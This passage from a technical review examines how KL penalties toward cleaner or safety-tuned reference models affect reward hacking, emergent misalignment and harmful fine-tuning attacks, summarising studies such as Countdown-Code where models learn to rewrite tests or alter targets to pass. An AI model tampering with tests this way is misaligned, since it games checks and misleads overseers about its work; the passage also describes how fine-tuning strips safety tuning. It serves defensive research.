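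Training also won't necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the developer caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target, as some early RLHF work did. Clipping the reward model's output to a fixed range is an easy precaution that makes sense to take before swapping the reference. It suits ordinary preference scores but not rewards whose extreme values are real, such as trading profits.

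### Clean data against penalties and prompts

The closest thing to a head-to-head comparison is an experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model plays an arithmetic game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. It receives a solution file and a test file and may edit both, so it can either write a correct expression or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to always pass. The training reward depends on passing the test and on correct formatting. A separate check of the arithmetic gives the true reward, which the basic runs never used for training. Any response that passes the test with a wrong expression counts as a hack.

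Khalifa and colleagues generated example solutions with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it failed to find an answer. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on this data and then trained them with GRPO.

After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. A developer who sampled a few hundred responses then might well have concluded that they were clean. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had learned to exploit the test. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96% of problems when it always chose the most likely token, and on 85% when it sampled. Its true reward fell as hacking rose, so hacks were replacing correct solutions that it had been able to find. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero under the same training.

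Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. With more hacks in the data, the models started hacking earlier, and two of them also ended with higher hacking rates. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80% whatever the proportion.

Khalifa and colleagues then compared four kinds of remedy on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model:

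| Remedy | What changed | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks before fine-tuning | Starting model | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |
| Penalising detected hacks | Reward | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Forbidding hacks in the prompt | Prompt | Below 20% | About 0.4 with a mild instruction, zero with a strict one |
| Inoculation prompting | Prompt, in training only | Almost none once the instruction was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |

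Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that describe the loophole and how to use it, then leaves that description out when the model is in use. The model cheated almost every time in training and hardly ever afterwards.

Even the largest penalty was mild. It deducted 0.75 from the reward for a hack, so a hack still earned 0.25 while an honest failure earned nothing. The drop in hacking is more impressive because the model could still gain reward by cheating on problems it couldn't solve. A developer who can detect tampering reliably could set the reward for a hack at or below that for a failure. The penalty also reduced hacking on other coding tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, hacks fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

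The two best remedies are filtering and a penalty. Filtering requires reliably checking every fine-tuning example once, while the penalty requires a detector that runs on every response during training. Detection is easy here because every hack involves editing a file. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where the one-time check is feasible and a penalty otherwise.

The experiment used the filtered checkpoint as the starting model for reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the improvement to a cleaner reference. If a KL penalty was on and the reference was a copy of that checkpoint, as is usual, filtering changed both the starting model and the reference. If the penalty was off, there was no reference. We can't tell which applies, because the published training settings list no KL coefficient and the training library, verl, can run with or without a penalty. Liu and colleagues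 used it both ways.

The starting weights were probably the main reason hacking stayed near zero. At β = 0.001, the penalty on even a very rare hack would be far smaller than the full point a hack gains over a failed attempt, so the KL term could not have kept hacking that low. The simpler explanation is that the model trained on filtered data almost never produced a hack, so the reward had almost no hacks to reinforce.

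Even with a clean start, two of eight models learned to hack when Khalifa and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached a hacking rate of about 60%. It always cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model trained on o4-mini's examples almost always rewrote the test. The form of a cheat can therefore be a clue to its source. A cheat that closely resembles examples in the fine-tuning data is probably inherited, but filtering that data is unlikely to remove a cheat that resembles nothing in it.

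### Errors that many prompts share

Hacking rose from almost zero to 96%, much more than we would expect at the ideal end point of training. A hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, so on each problem the odds of one against the other should stay the same as in the reference model. Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer.

The experiment used a tiny transformer, with 101,706 parameters, trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There are only 100 possible two-digit answers, few enough to compute the exact probability of each one. The checker accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer for every problem. The number of accepted errors stayed fixed, while the number of problems that shared the same planted answer varied from one to all 64. The main runs had no KL penalty, so the flaw could pass only through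 the starting model.

At the start, planted answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each problem had its own planted answer, that share fell to 2.5% during training and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems shared one, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%, though the share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. With triple the learning rate, the shared answer took over in most cases and its share rose by 60 percentage points on average, while the separate answers still became rarer.

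The cause is that the problems share parameters, so training on a problem that accepts an answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on one that rejects it lowers it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a planted answer disappeared.

Roughly, a wrong answer becomes more common when the share of its probability that falls on problems where it is accepted is larger than the current pass rate. A developer can estimate both quantities without knowing the right answers. But the rule covers only one of the effects involved, and Li and colleagues found that the others are about as large.

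This fits the Countdown-Code result, where rewriting the test works on every problem. It also fits Zhang's study, cited by Li and colleagues, of test suites that accept some incorrect programs. Those errors were specific to individual tasks, and reinforcement learning did not make them more common on each task. Li and colleagues present the connection as a hypothesis because nobody has measured the relevant quantities in either setting.

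They also varied β, with the base model as both starting model and reference. In the condition where each problem had its own planted answer, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of planted answers to its original level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some of the lost accuracy is probably due to ordinary mistakes, because a pass multiplies a response's odds by only about 28 at that β. Still, the flaw grew with β, as expected of an inherited flaw. Training discouraged each planted answer through the other 63 problems, where that answer failed, and not through the reward on the problem itself. A sweep over β therefore measures the total pressure that training puts on a flaw, including pressure from other prompts.

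Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference has a better mix of accepted answers than training would reach without the penalty. This suggests checking a candidate reference before switching to it, by training once at β = 0 and comparing the share of accepted responses that show the flaw with the same share for the candidate. If the candidate's share is higher, a strong penalty towards it will probably make the flaw more common.

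### Choosing which reward errors to repair

Li and colleagues also tested how much a stronger reward helps. They gave the model two kinds of planted answer, one shared by all 64 problems and one specific to each problem. They then compared two repairs to the checker, one that made it reject the shared answer and one that made it reject all the specific answers. Each repair removed 64 pairs of a problem and an accepted wrong answer, so the two are equal by a simple count of errors.

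At the higher learning rate, removing the shared answer led to true accuracy 38 percentage points higher than removing the specific ones. At the learning rate that the selection rule would pick, the gap was 8 points (98.7% against 90.9%), so the 38-point gap applies to training that is already prone to amplify the shared error. The checker's pass rate stayed above 97% with either repair and did not reveal the difference. A developer with limited time should first repair errors that the model makes often and that the checker accepts on many prompts.

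*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes learning a correction to the flawed reward for cases where no good reference is available. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and fits a correction to add to the reward in the next round. The fitting procedure discourages changes where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

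In this method, the reference policy supplies examples for comparison, so it doesn't have to perform well. Across four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, training on the repaired reward produced better policies than training on the flawed reward with a constraint that kept the policy near the reference. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

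Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated preferences using the true reward and did not test language models. In the insulin task, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The results show that preference comparisons can repair a reward without a good reference, but the cost of collecting enough of them for a language model is unknown.

### The missing experiment

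None of these studies tests every combination of the two remedies. Doing so would take four training runs, each pairing a raw or clean reference with a weak or strong reward, all from the same starting model and with the same β. Researchers would measure how often the flaw occurs, what share of accepted responses to each prompt contain it, and true task performance.

Countdown-Code already provides most of what the experiment needs. Fine-tuning with and without the hacks produces two checkpoints whose training data differ in fewer than 200 of 15,599 examples, so they should differ little except in their tendency to hack. All four runs could start from the contaminated checkpoint, and each checkpoint could serve as the reference in two of them. The weak reward would be the test result alone, and the strong reward would add a penalty for tampering. Khalifa and colleagues report that none of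 their experiments took more than 60 hours on two GPUs, so three repetitions of all four runs would take up to about 720 hours on such a machine, and somewhat more with a reference model in memory.

With β at 0.001, the choice of reference would probably make no visible difference, so a value near 0.1 would be a better first choice. The runs would also have to last long enough for the penalty to pull the policy away from its contaminated starting weights.

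The formula for the ideal end point predicts that the clean reference will lower the log-odds of the flaw by the same amount under either reward, even if the percentage-point drop is much larger under the weak one. Comparing the measured reductions in log-odds would show how far real training departs from the formula, and whether a developer who has already fixed the reward still gains anything from changing the reference.

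Four more runs from the filtered checkpoint, with the same combinations of reference and reward, would isolate the effect of the starting weights. They would show how much of the benefit that Khalifa and colleagues found is available to a team that can change the reference but must keep its starting model.

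## Using a safety-tuned model as the reference

A safety-tuned model is often the easiest clean reference to obtain. Many developers of open models release both a base model and an instruction-tuned version that refuses harmful requests, and a team with its own base model can make a safety-tuned version by supervised fine-tuning. Several groups have trained models with a KL penalty towards a safe model, but nearly always started training from that same model. Their results therefore provide much less evidence about whether the penalty can repair a flawed model than about how well it keeps a safe model safe.

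### Making a safety-tuned reference

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers so that it does not learn to refuse everything.

Another method has a model correct its own answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They asked it to criticise each answer using a principle picked at random from 16, and then to rewrite the answer. Each prompt yielded four revisions, although the first almost always removed most of the harm. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than the helpful model, but also less helpful.

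Lost helpfulness matters in a reference because the penalty pulls the policy towards everything the reference does. Ideally, safety tuning would change nothing except the unsafe answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for restoring safety to reasoning models, approaches this by training a model on its own answers after a filter has removed the unsafe ones. If A is the set of safe answers to a prompt, the distribution over A that lies closest to the model π is the model's own, rescaled:

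$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(A \mid x)} \;\text{ for } y \in A, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = -\log \pi(A \mid x)$$

For a model that answers safely 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.92 nats. Training on another model's safe answers increases this divergence whenever the two models assign different relative probabilities to those answers.

With β = 0.1, replacing π with q as the reference would be equivalent to adding 0.09 to the reward of every safe answer and ruling out the unsafe ones. The policy's preferences among safe answers would not change. A reference trained on another model's refusals would also introduce that model's wording. Real fine-tuning only approximates q, and *ThinkSafe* cautions that a small divergence does not by itself determine how well the model performs afterwards.

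### How the penalty acts on different prompts

On harmful requests, the penalty pulls the policy towards refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models on 330 harmful instructions. The Gemma-7B base model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of them, and its safety-tuned version did so for 2.1%. If we treat these averages as rates on a single prompt, the log-odds of a harmful answer differ by 5.6 nats. Replacing the base model with the tuned one as the reference would then have the same effect as adding 0.56 to the reward for non-harmful answers at β = 0.1, but only 0.006 at β = 0.001.

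Neither model often refuses ordinary requests, so on those requests the penalty acts on their other differences, such as length, formatting and hedging. Rewards often don't depend on these features, so the reference determines them, and a policy trained for long enough would pick up the tuned model's style along with its refusals.

The penalty also depends on the training prompts. A run on mathematics problems alone contains no harmful requests, so the penalty can affect refusals only indirectly, through shared parameters. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead computes the divergence from the original safe model on a separate set of safety prompts, while the task data drive the rest of the training. It uses forward KL, which penalises a loss of refusals less strongly than the standard divergence does. If the refusal rate on a prompt falls from 99% to 50%, forward KL is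 0.64 nats and the standard divergence is 1.61.

### Which reference Constitutional AI used

Constitutional AI looks like an early example of training with a clean reference, since its second stage started reinforcement learning from the model produced by critique and revision. That model also generated the pairs of responses that an AI judge compared to produce the reward model's harmlessness data. It was probably the KL reference as well, because Bai and colleagues reused the settings of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which penalised drift from the initial policy.

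However, the penalty could only have had a small effect, because its coefficient was 0.001. At that setting, a response that is 1,000 times rarer under the reference loses only 0.007 of reward. According to the earlier paper, the penalty probably had a very minor impact and might be unnecessary, since the divergence was typically below 100 nats.

The supervised stage must therefore have helped mainly through the starting weights and the reward model's data. Bai and colleagues compared their model with ordinary RLHF runs that started from a pretrained model and used a different reward model, so the starting model, the reward and probably the reference all differed. They also found that overtrained policies became too harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers to hostile prompts. The reward seems to have caused these problems, and a KL penalty this small could hardly have prevented them.

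*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaces the reference between rounds of training. The first round uses the supervised model Alpaca-7B as both starting model and reference, and the second uses the policy that the first produced. This new reference is cleaner than Alpaca-7B only to the extent that the first round's reward made it so. If the reward and β stay the same, the ideal second round adds the same reward term to the log-odds again, so the two rounds together have the same optimum as one round with the original reference and half the β.

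### Preventing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a safe model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden vulnerabilities, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents it.

The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. Each dataset had 5,400 training examples. The original instruct model was both the starting model and the reference, and only the penalty changed between runs. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned from the harmful examples rather than from a reward. The KL weight was 0.1, which is not comparable to β = 0.1 in reinforcement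 learning because it was set relative to a supervised loss.

Kaczér and colleagues then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, and they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored low on alignment but was still coherent. A second test used held-out questions from the training domain. The figures show the share of misaligned answers without the penalty and with it:

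| Training data | Unrelated questions, 7B | Unrelated questions, 32B | Training domain, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 4.2% → 0.0% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 40.8% → 5.8% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 35.4% → 2.5% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 40.8% → 2.9% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by at least 85% in every case. It also made answers more coherent. After training on legal advice, the 7B model gave incoherent answers 2.3% of the time with the penalty and 22.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern holds across both sizes and all four datasets.

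The last column shows that the penalty also weakened the behaviour the examples directly taught. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants customers to be able to teach its models unusual behaviour. How well the penalty prevents broad misalignment without blocking the taught behaviour depends on the data. On code, a weight of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left insecure coding almost unchanged at 50%. On legal advice, the same weight still left 18% broad misalignment. A weight of 0.3 reduced that to below 0.1%, but the model also learned little of the taught behaviour, giving bad legal advice only 0.6% of the time.

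Further tests measured how the penalty affects harmless learning. In the first, models simplified arithmetic expressions, and the penalty did not hurt performance when the operators had their usual meanings. When Kaczér and colleagues redefined the operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The second test was question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

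The original model answered none of the Faroese questions correctly, so low initial accuracy cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the redefined operators contradict answers to which the original model assigns very high probability, and the penalty is largest for tokens to which the reference assigns almost none. The Faroese task requires new knowledge, but the model picks each answer out of a passage, so it needs few tokens that the reference makes very unlikely.

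The third test used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% with no penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1, averaged over three runs. It reached 78.3% at β = 0.3 and ended at 61.3% at β = 1, lower than before training. The test measured only learning, so the evidence that the penalty prevents misalignment comes from supervised training alone.

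Kaczér and colleagues preferred a different defence, which mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. They left out refusals and chose examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than a safe one does. Adding 5% of these examples cut broad misalignment in the 7B model by 94% on average. The model could still learn the redefined operators, but its answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty. For the 32B model, the KL penalty prevented more misalignment than the 5% mixture on medical and security advice. A team that controls its training data should try this mixture before using a strong KL penalty.

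### What happens when the penalty stops

The protection may last only as long as the penalty does. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but found that the misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that learning to be harmful in general takes smaller changes to a model's weights than learning to be harmful in only one domain, and that the general solution is also more stable. On this account, the penalty holds the model at the narrow solution, and ordinary training then moves it to the general one.

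Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Lowering β to zero partway through training is therefore risky if the data that caused the problem are still in use.

Measurements of emergent misalignment can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A team testing a penalty should check that the penalty has not merely changed answer length.

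### Concentrating the penalty on refusal

A KL penalty on every token restricts the whole response, although safety may depend mostly on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues showed that safety tuning mostly changes those tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the untuned base model to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Fine-tuning can quickly undo the effect of safety tuning. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

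Their remedy was to constrain the opening tokens much more tightly than the rest. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each token of a training example pushes the model to make that token likelier. Qi and colleagues multiply the push at position t by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π_aligned is the frozen safe model. The weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the token becomes more likely under the policy than under the safe model. β_t is set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is about seven times as likely under the policy as under the safe model, the weight is 0.04 if β_t is 2 and 0.90 if β_t is 0.1. So the opening of the response soon stops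 changing, while the rest can keep adapting to the task.

Fine-tuning with the safe model as both starting model and reference reduced the success rate of the harmful-example attack from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. Performance on harmless fine-tuning tasks suffered little. The largest loss was on grade-school mathematics with the Llama model, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

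*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) chooses the tokens by meaning as well as position. Its method, PACT, compares an instruct model with its base model on harmful prompts and selects the 50 tokens whose probability safety tuning raised most, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had no such effect. PACT then applies a KL penalty only to the relative probabilities of these 50 tokens, giving more weight to the more safety-related ones.

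In their tests, 10% of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on mathematics mixed with this data, attacks from the HarmBench test set succeeded 94.5% of the time without a defence, 80% with Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first five tokens, and 29.5% with PACT. Qi and colleagues' method lowered mathematics accuracy from 82% to 56%, while PACT kept it at 81%. So constraining the first five tokens can fail with other models and data, and even with PACT, attacks succeeded about four times as often as before fine-tuning.

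Wang and colleagues also added the parts of PACT one at a time, this time on news classification. With an ordinary KL penalty over all tokens, HarmBench attacks succeeded 73% of the time. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered that to 69%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in the reference's predictions when it is given only the answer so far, without the request. They added these predictions because, in supervised training, the reference predicts each next token from a harmful request and the harmful answer so far, and in that context it no longer gives refusal much probability.

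This step changed the reference distribution but kept the starting weights and training data the same, which few experiments do. The result suggests that a developer can get a cleaner reference from an existing model by changing its context, without further training. The size of the gain may depend on which parts were already in place, since Wang and colleagues added them in a fixed order.

The 73% figure for an ordinary KL penalty seems to conflict with Kaczér and colleagues' results, but the two studies tested different things. Kaczér's group mainly measured whether bad advice spread to unrelated questions, while Wang and colleagues trained the model on harmful requests and then tested it on more of them. In both studies, an ordinary penalty only partly stopped the model from learning what its training data directly taught.

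### Preventing a flaw and removing an old one

None of these studies trains an already flawed model towards a separate safe reference. When the starting model is also the reference, the penalty only has to preserve safe behaviour. Suppose instead that the starting model complies with a harmful request 95% of the time and a separate reference does so 1% of the time. The divergence on that prompt starts at 4.2 nats, which subtracts 0.42 from the reward at β = 0.1. Training now has to remove existing behaviour, and a penalty strong enough to prevent a flaw may do this too slowly or be too weak to do it at all.

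In reinforcement learning, a policy that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reinforce, so the penalty has to work mainly by making harmful answers less likely. The penalty may also give little guidance after the opening words, because once a flawed policy has begun to comply, a safety-tuned reference often assigns a fairly high probability to the harmful continuation. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of one, and 57% when they supplied 40.

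A developer can make the reference more robust before using it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests. Harmful continuations fell to between 3% and 5%, while the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. They did not use the resulting model as a KL reference, but a KL penalty computed against it should penalise a harmful answer well beyond its first words.

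Training on an unrelated task does not reliably remove an existing flaw either. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics or code tasks. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3 percentage points on average, whereas supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25. Safe models stayed fairly safe; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 14% to 17% on the largest set of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 63%, still gave harmful answers 53% or 38% of the time, depending on the training algorithm.

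Cho and colleagues explain the stability with the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. If the reward is unrelated to safety, the optimal policy is exactly as safe as its reference. But β was only 0.0001 or 0.001 in the runs they trained themselves, so the KL penalty probably contributed little. The policies more likely stayed close to their starting models because nothing in the training favoured a change in how they respond to harmful requests.

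Teams have usually repaired damaged models in other ways. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes methods that merge a safe model's parameters into the damaged one, use the safe model's weights to filter out harmful updates, or inject its internal activations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that further targeted training almost fully restored safety in three models that had lost it during ordinary fine-tuning.

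A model's weakened refusals can be restored with very few safety examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that 10 reduced successful attacks to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened a model's refusals, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Such easy recovery probably means that the refusals were shallow to begin with, so later training could remove them again just as easily.

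If a safe earlier checkpoint exists and little valuable training has happened since, the better-supported choice is to use it as both the starting model and the reference. Otherwise, a team can repair the current model with a small set of safety examples and use the repaired version for both. A separate safe reference makes more sense when the team has to keep the flawed weights, or when the repair doesn't last through further training. The training prompts would then need to include harmful requests, and β would need to be closer to 0.1 than to 0.001.

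## Using a model trained on filtered data

With filtering, the developer removes the examples that taught the flaw and trains again, whereas safety tuning adds good examples on top of what the model has already learned. Filtering and retraining is usually a small job for fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data it means building a new base model. Whether the new base model gives a cleaner reference depends on the kind of flaw.

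### A precedent from robot control

Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, changed the reference in this way for offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. Such a policy tends to drift towards actions absent from the recordings, because no new experience corrects overestimates of their value. A common remedy is to keep the policy close to a model that imitates the recordings. This model, which Siegel and colleagues call the prior, serves as the reference model.

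Plain imitation works badly when the recordings mix good and bad behaviour, because the prior then pulls the policy towards both. Siegel and colleagues therefore trained a weighted prior to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\log \pi_{\text{prior}}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here a_t is the action recorded in situation s_t, R_t is the reward that followed in the recording (plus an estimate of the reward that would have come after the recording ended), and V(s_t) is the current policy's expected reward from s_t. The function f is 1 when R_t is at least V(s_t) and 0 otherwise. If the expected reward is 40, a recording with a reward of 55 counts in full and one with a reward of 25 does not count. Once the expected reward rises to 60, neither recording counts. Setting f to 1 everywhere gives plain imitation.

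One experiment compared the two priors on a simulated robot arm with seven tasks, from reaching for a block to stacking it on another and letting go. The recordings came from an agent that was learning all seven at once, so actions that suited one task could spoil another. On the full stacking task, policies scored 77.9 on average with the weighted prior, 53.5 with the plain one and 0.2 with none. On reaching, the easiest task, the difference was small, with scores of 182.3 for the weighted prior and 178.3 for the plain one.

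Every policy started from random weights, so the comparison changed the reference but not the starting model. The penalty's strength may still have differed, because Siegel and colleagues fixed how far the policy could move from the prior and let the algorithm adjust the equivalent of β. The algorithm they used for the robot arm also trains the policy on actions that the prior proposes, so a better prior supplies better training examples. On four easier tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, the weighted prior raised scores by 2% to 19% with this algorithm. With another algorithm, in which the policy proposes its own actions, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4% to a gain of 5%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the prior's proposed actions rather than the penalty.

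Supervised fine-tuning is also imitation, and deleting flawed examples beforehand amounts to giving them a weight of zero. But Siegel and colleagues used the reward itself to decide what to keep, which is safe only if the reward measures what the designer wants. A program that rewrites its own tests gets full reward, so a filter based on the reward would keep it. To remove a flaw that increases the reward, a developer needs a detector that does not rely on the reward. The weighted prior also kept changing during training, whereas the reference in language-model fine-tuning usually stays frozen.

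### Filtering fine-tuning data

The developer first defines the flaw precisely enough that two people would label the same examples the same way. "Cheats on the task" is too vague, but a script can check for "changes a file it was not asked to change". If no script can detect the flaw, the developer can train a classifier on labelled examples or have a language model apply the definition.

The detector's accuracy determines how much cleaner the reference becomes. Suppose it removes a share ρ of the flawed examples and a share φ of the acceptable ones. If the retrained model reproduces the proportions in its data, then

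$$\frac{\text{odds of the flaw after filtering}}{\text{odds of the flaw before filtering}} = \frac{1-\rho}{1-\varphi}$$

A detector that finds 98% of the flawed examples and wrongly removes 10% of the good ones lowers the log-odds by 3.8 nats. Using the retrained model as the reference is then worth 0.38 of reward at β = 0.1, but only 0.004 at β = 0.001. Finding 99.8% of the flawed examples would lower the log-odds by another 2.3 nats, while avoiding every wrongful removal would lower them by only 0.1. When data is plentiful, it therefore makes sense to set the detector to remove too much. The formula overstates the benefit if the base model already had the flaw before fine-tuning.

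Cheating is most common on hard prompts, so deleting the examples that contain it can leave the dataset short of hard problems. The new reference model may then assign too little probability to correct solutions to those problems. When a correct answer is available, it is better to replace the flawed one than to delete the whole example.

Retraining should start from the same checkpoint as the original fine-tuning and use the same settings. The contaminated and clean models should then differ in little except the flaw, so swapping one for the other as the reference has few side effects. Training the contaminated model further on clean data would only weaken the flaw it had already learned.

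Finally, the developer needs to estimate how many flawed examples the detector missed by reading a random sample of the examples it kept. In Countdown-Code, heavy hacking emerged when hacks made up only 1.2% of the data, so the sample has to be large enough to detect a much lower rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples with no flaws.

A second detector that works differently can help estimate, with less work, how many flawed examples remain. Suppose one detector flags 400 truly flawed examples and another flags 300, with 240 in common. If they miss examples independently, the total is about 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. Together they found 460, so about 40 remain. Real detectors tend to miss the same subtle cases, so the number remaining is probably higher.

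### Filtering pretraining data

Pretraining data contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built one to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from research papers on the subject and kept 6,178 of them as a blocklist. They ran a small classifier on the text of any document with at least two of these terms to determine whether to remove it.

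On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. That share was probably much lower on ordinary web text, where dangerous documents are far rarer than in the test set. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents. They trained another with the blocklist alone for most of pretraining and added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens.

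The researchers kept the total amount of training text the same. For the model whose data was filtered with the classifier, they replaced the documents removed from the final training stage with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the training data still included plenty of ordinary science.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested them on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

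| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models were then attacked by training them on papers about the missing material. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. None of the models was used as a KL reference, where resistance to retraining matters less because the weights stay frozen.

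The penalty from such a reference may also be small. Suppose the policy picks the right answer to a four-option question 90% of the time, while the filtered reference gives each option 25%. The divergence is 0.95 nats, which means a penalty of about 0.1 of reward at β = 0.1. If the training prompts included such questions but the reward did not depend on the answers, the policy would eventually end up guessing. However, even a modest reward for correct answers would outweigh the penalty.

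The filtered models could also use dangerous information given in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract, the models answered questions about it well. A filtered reference may therefore have the same weakness as a safety-tuned one, in that the policy incurs most of the penalty when it states a dangerous fact and little when it goes on to use that fact.

### Testing the classifier on real documents

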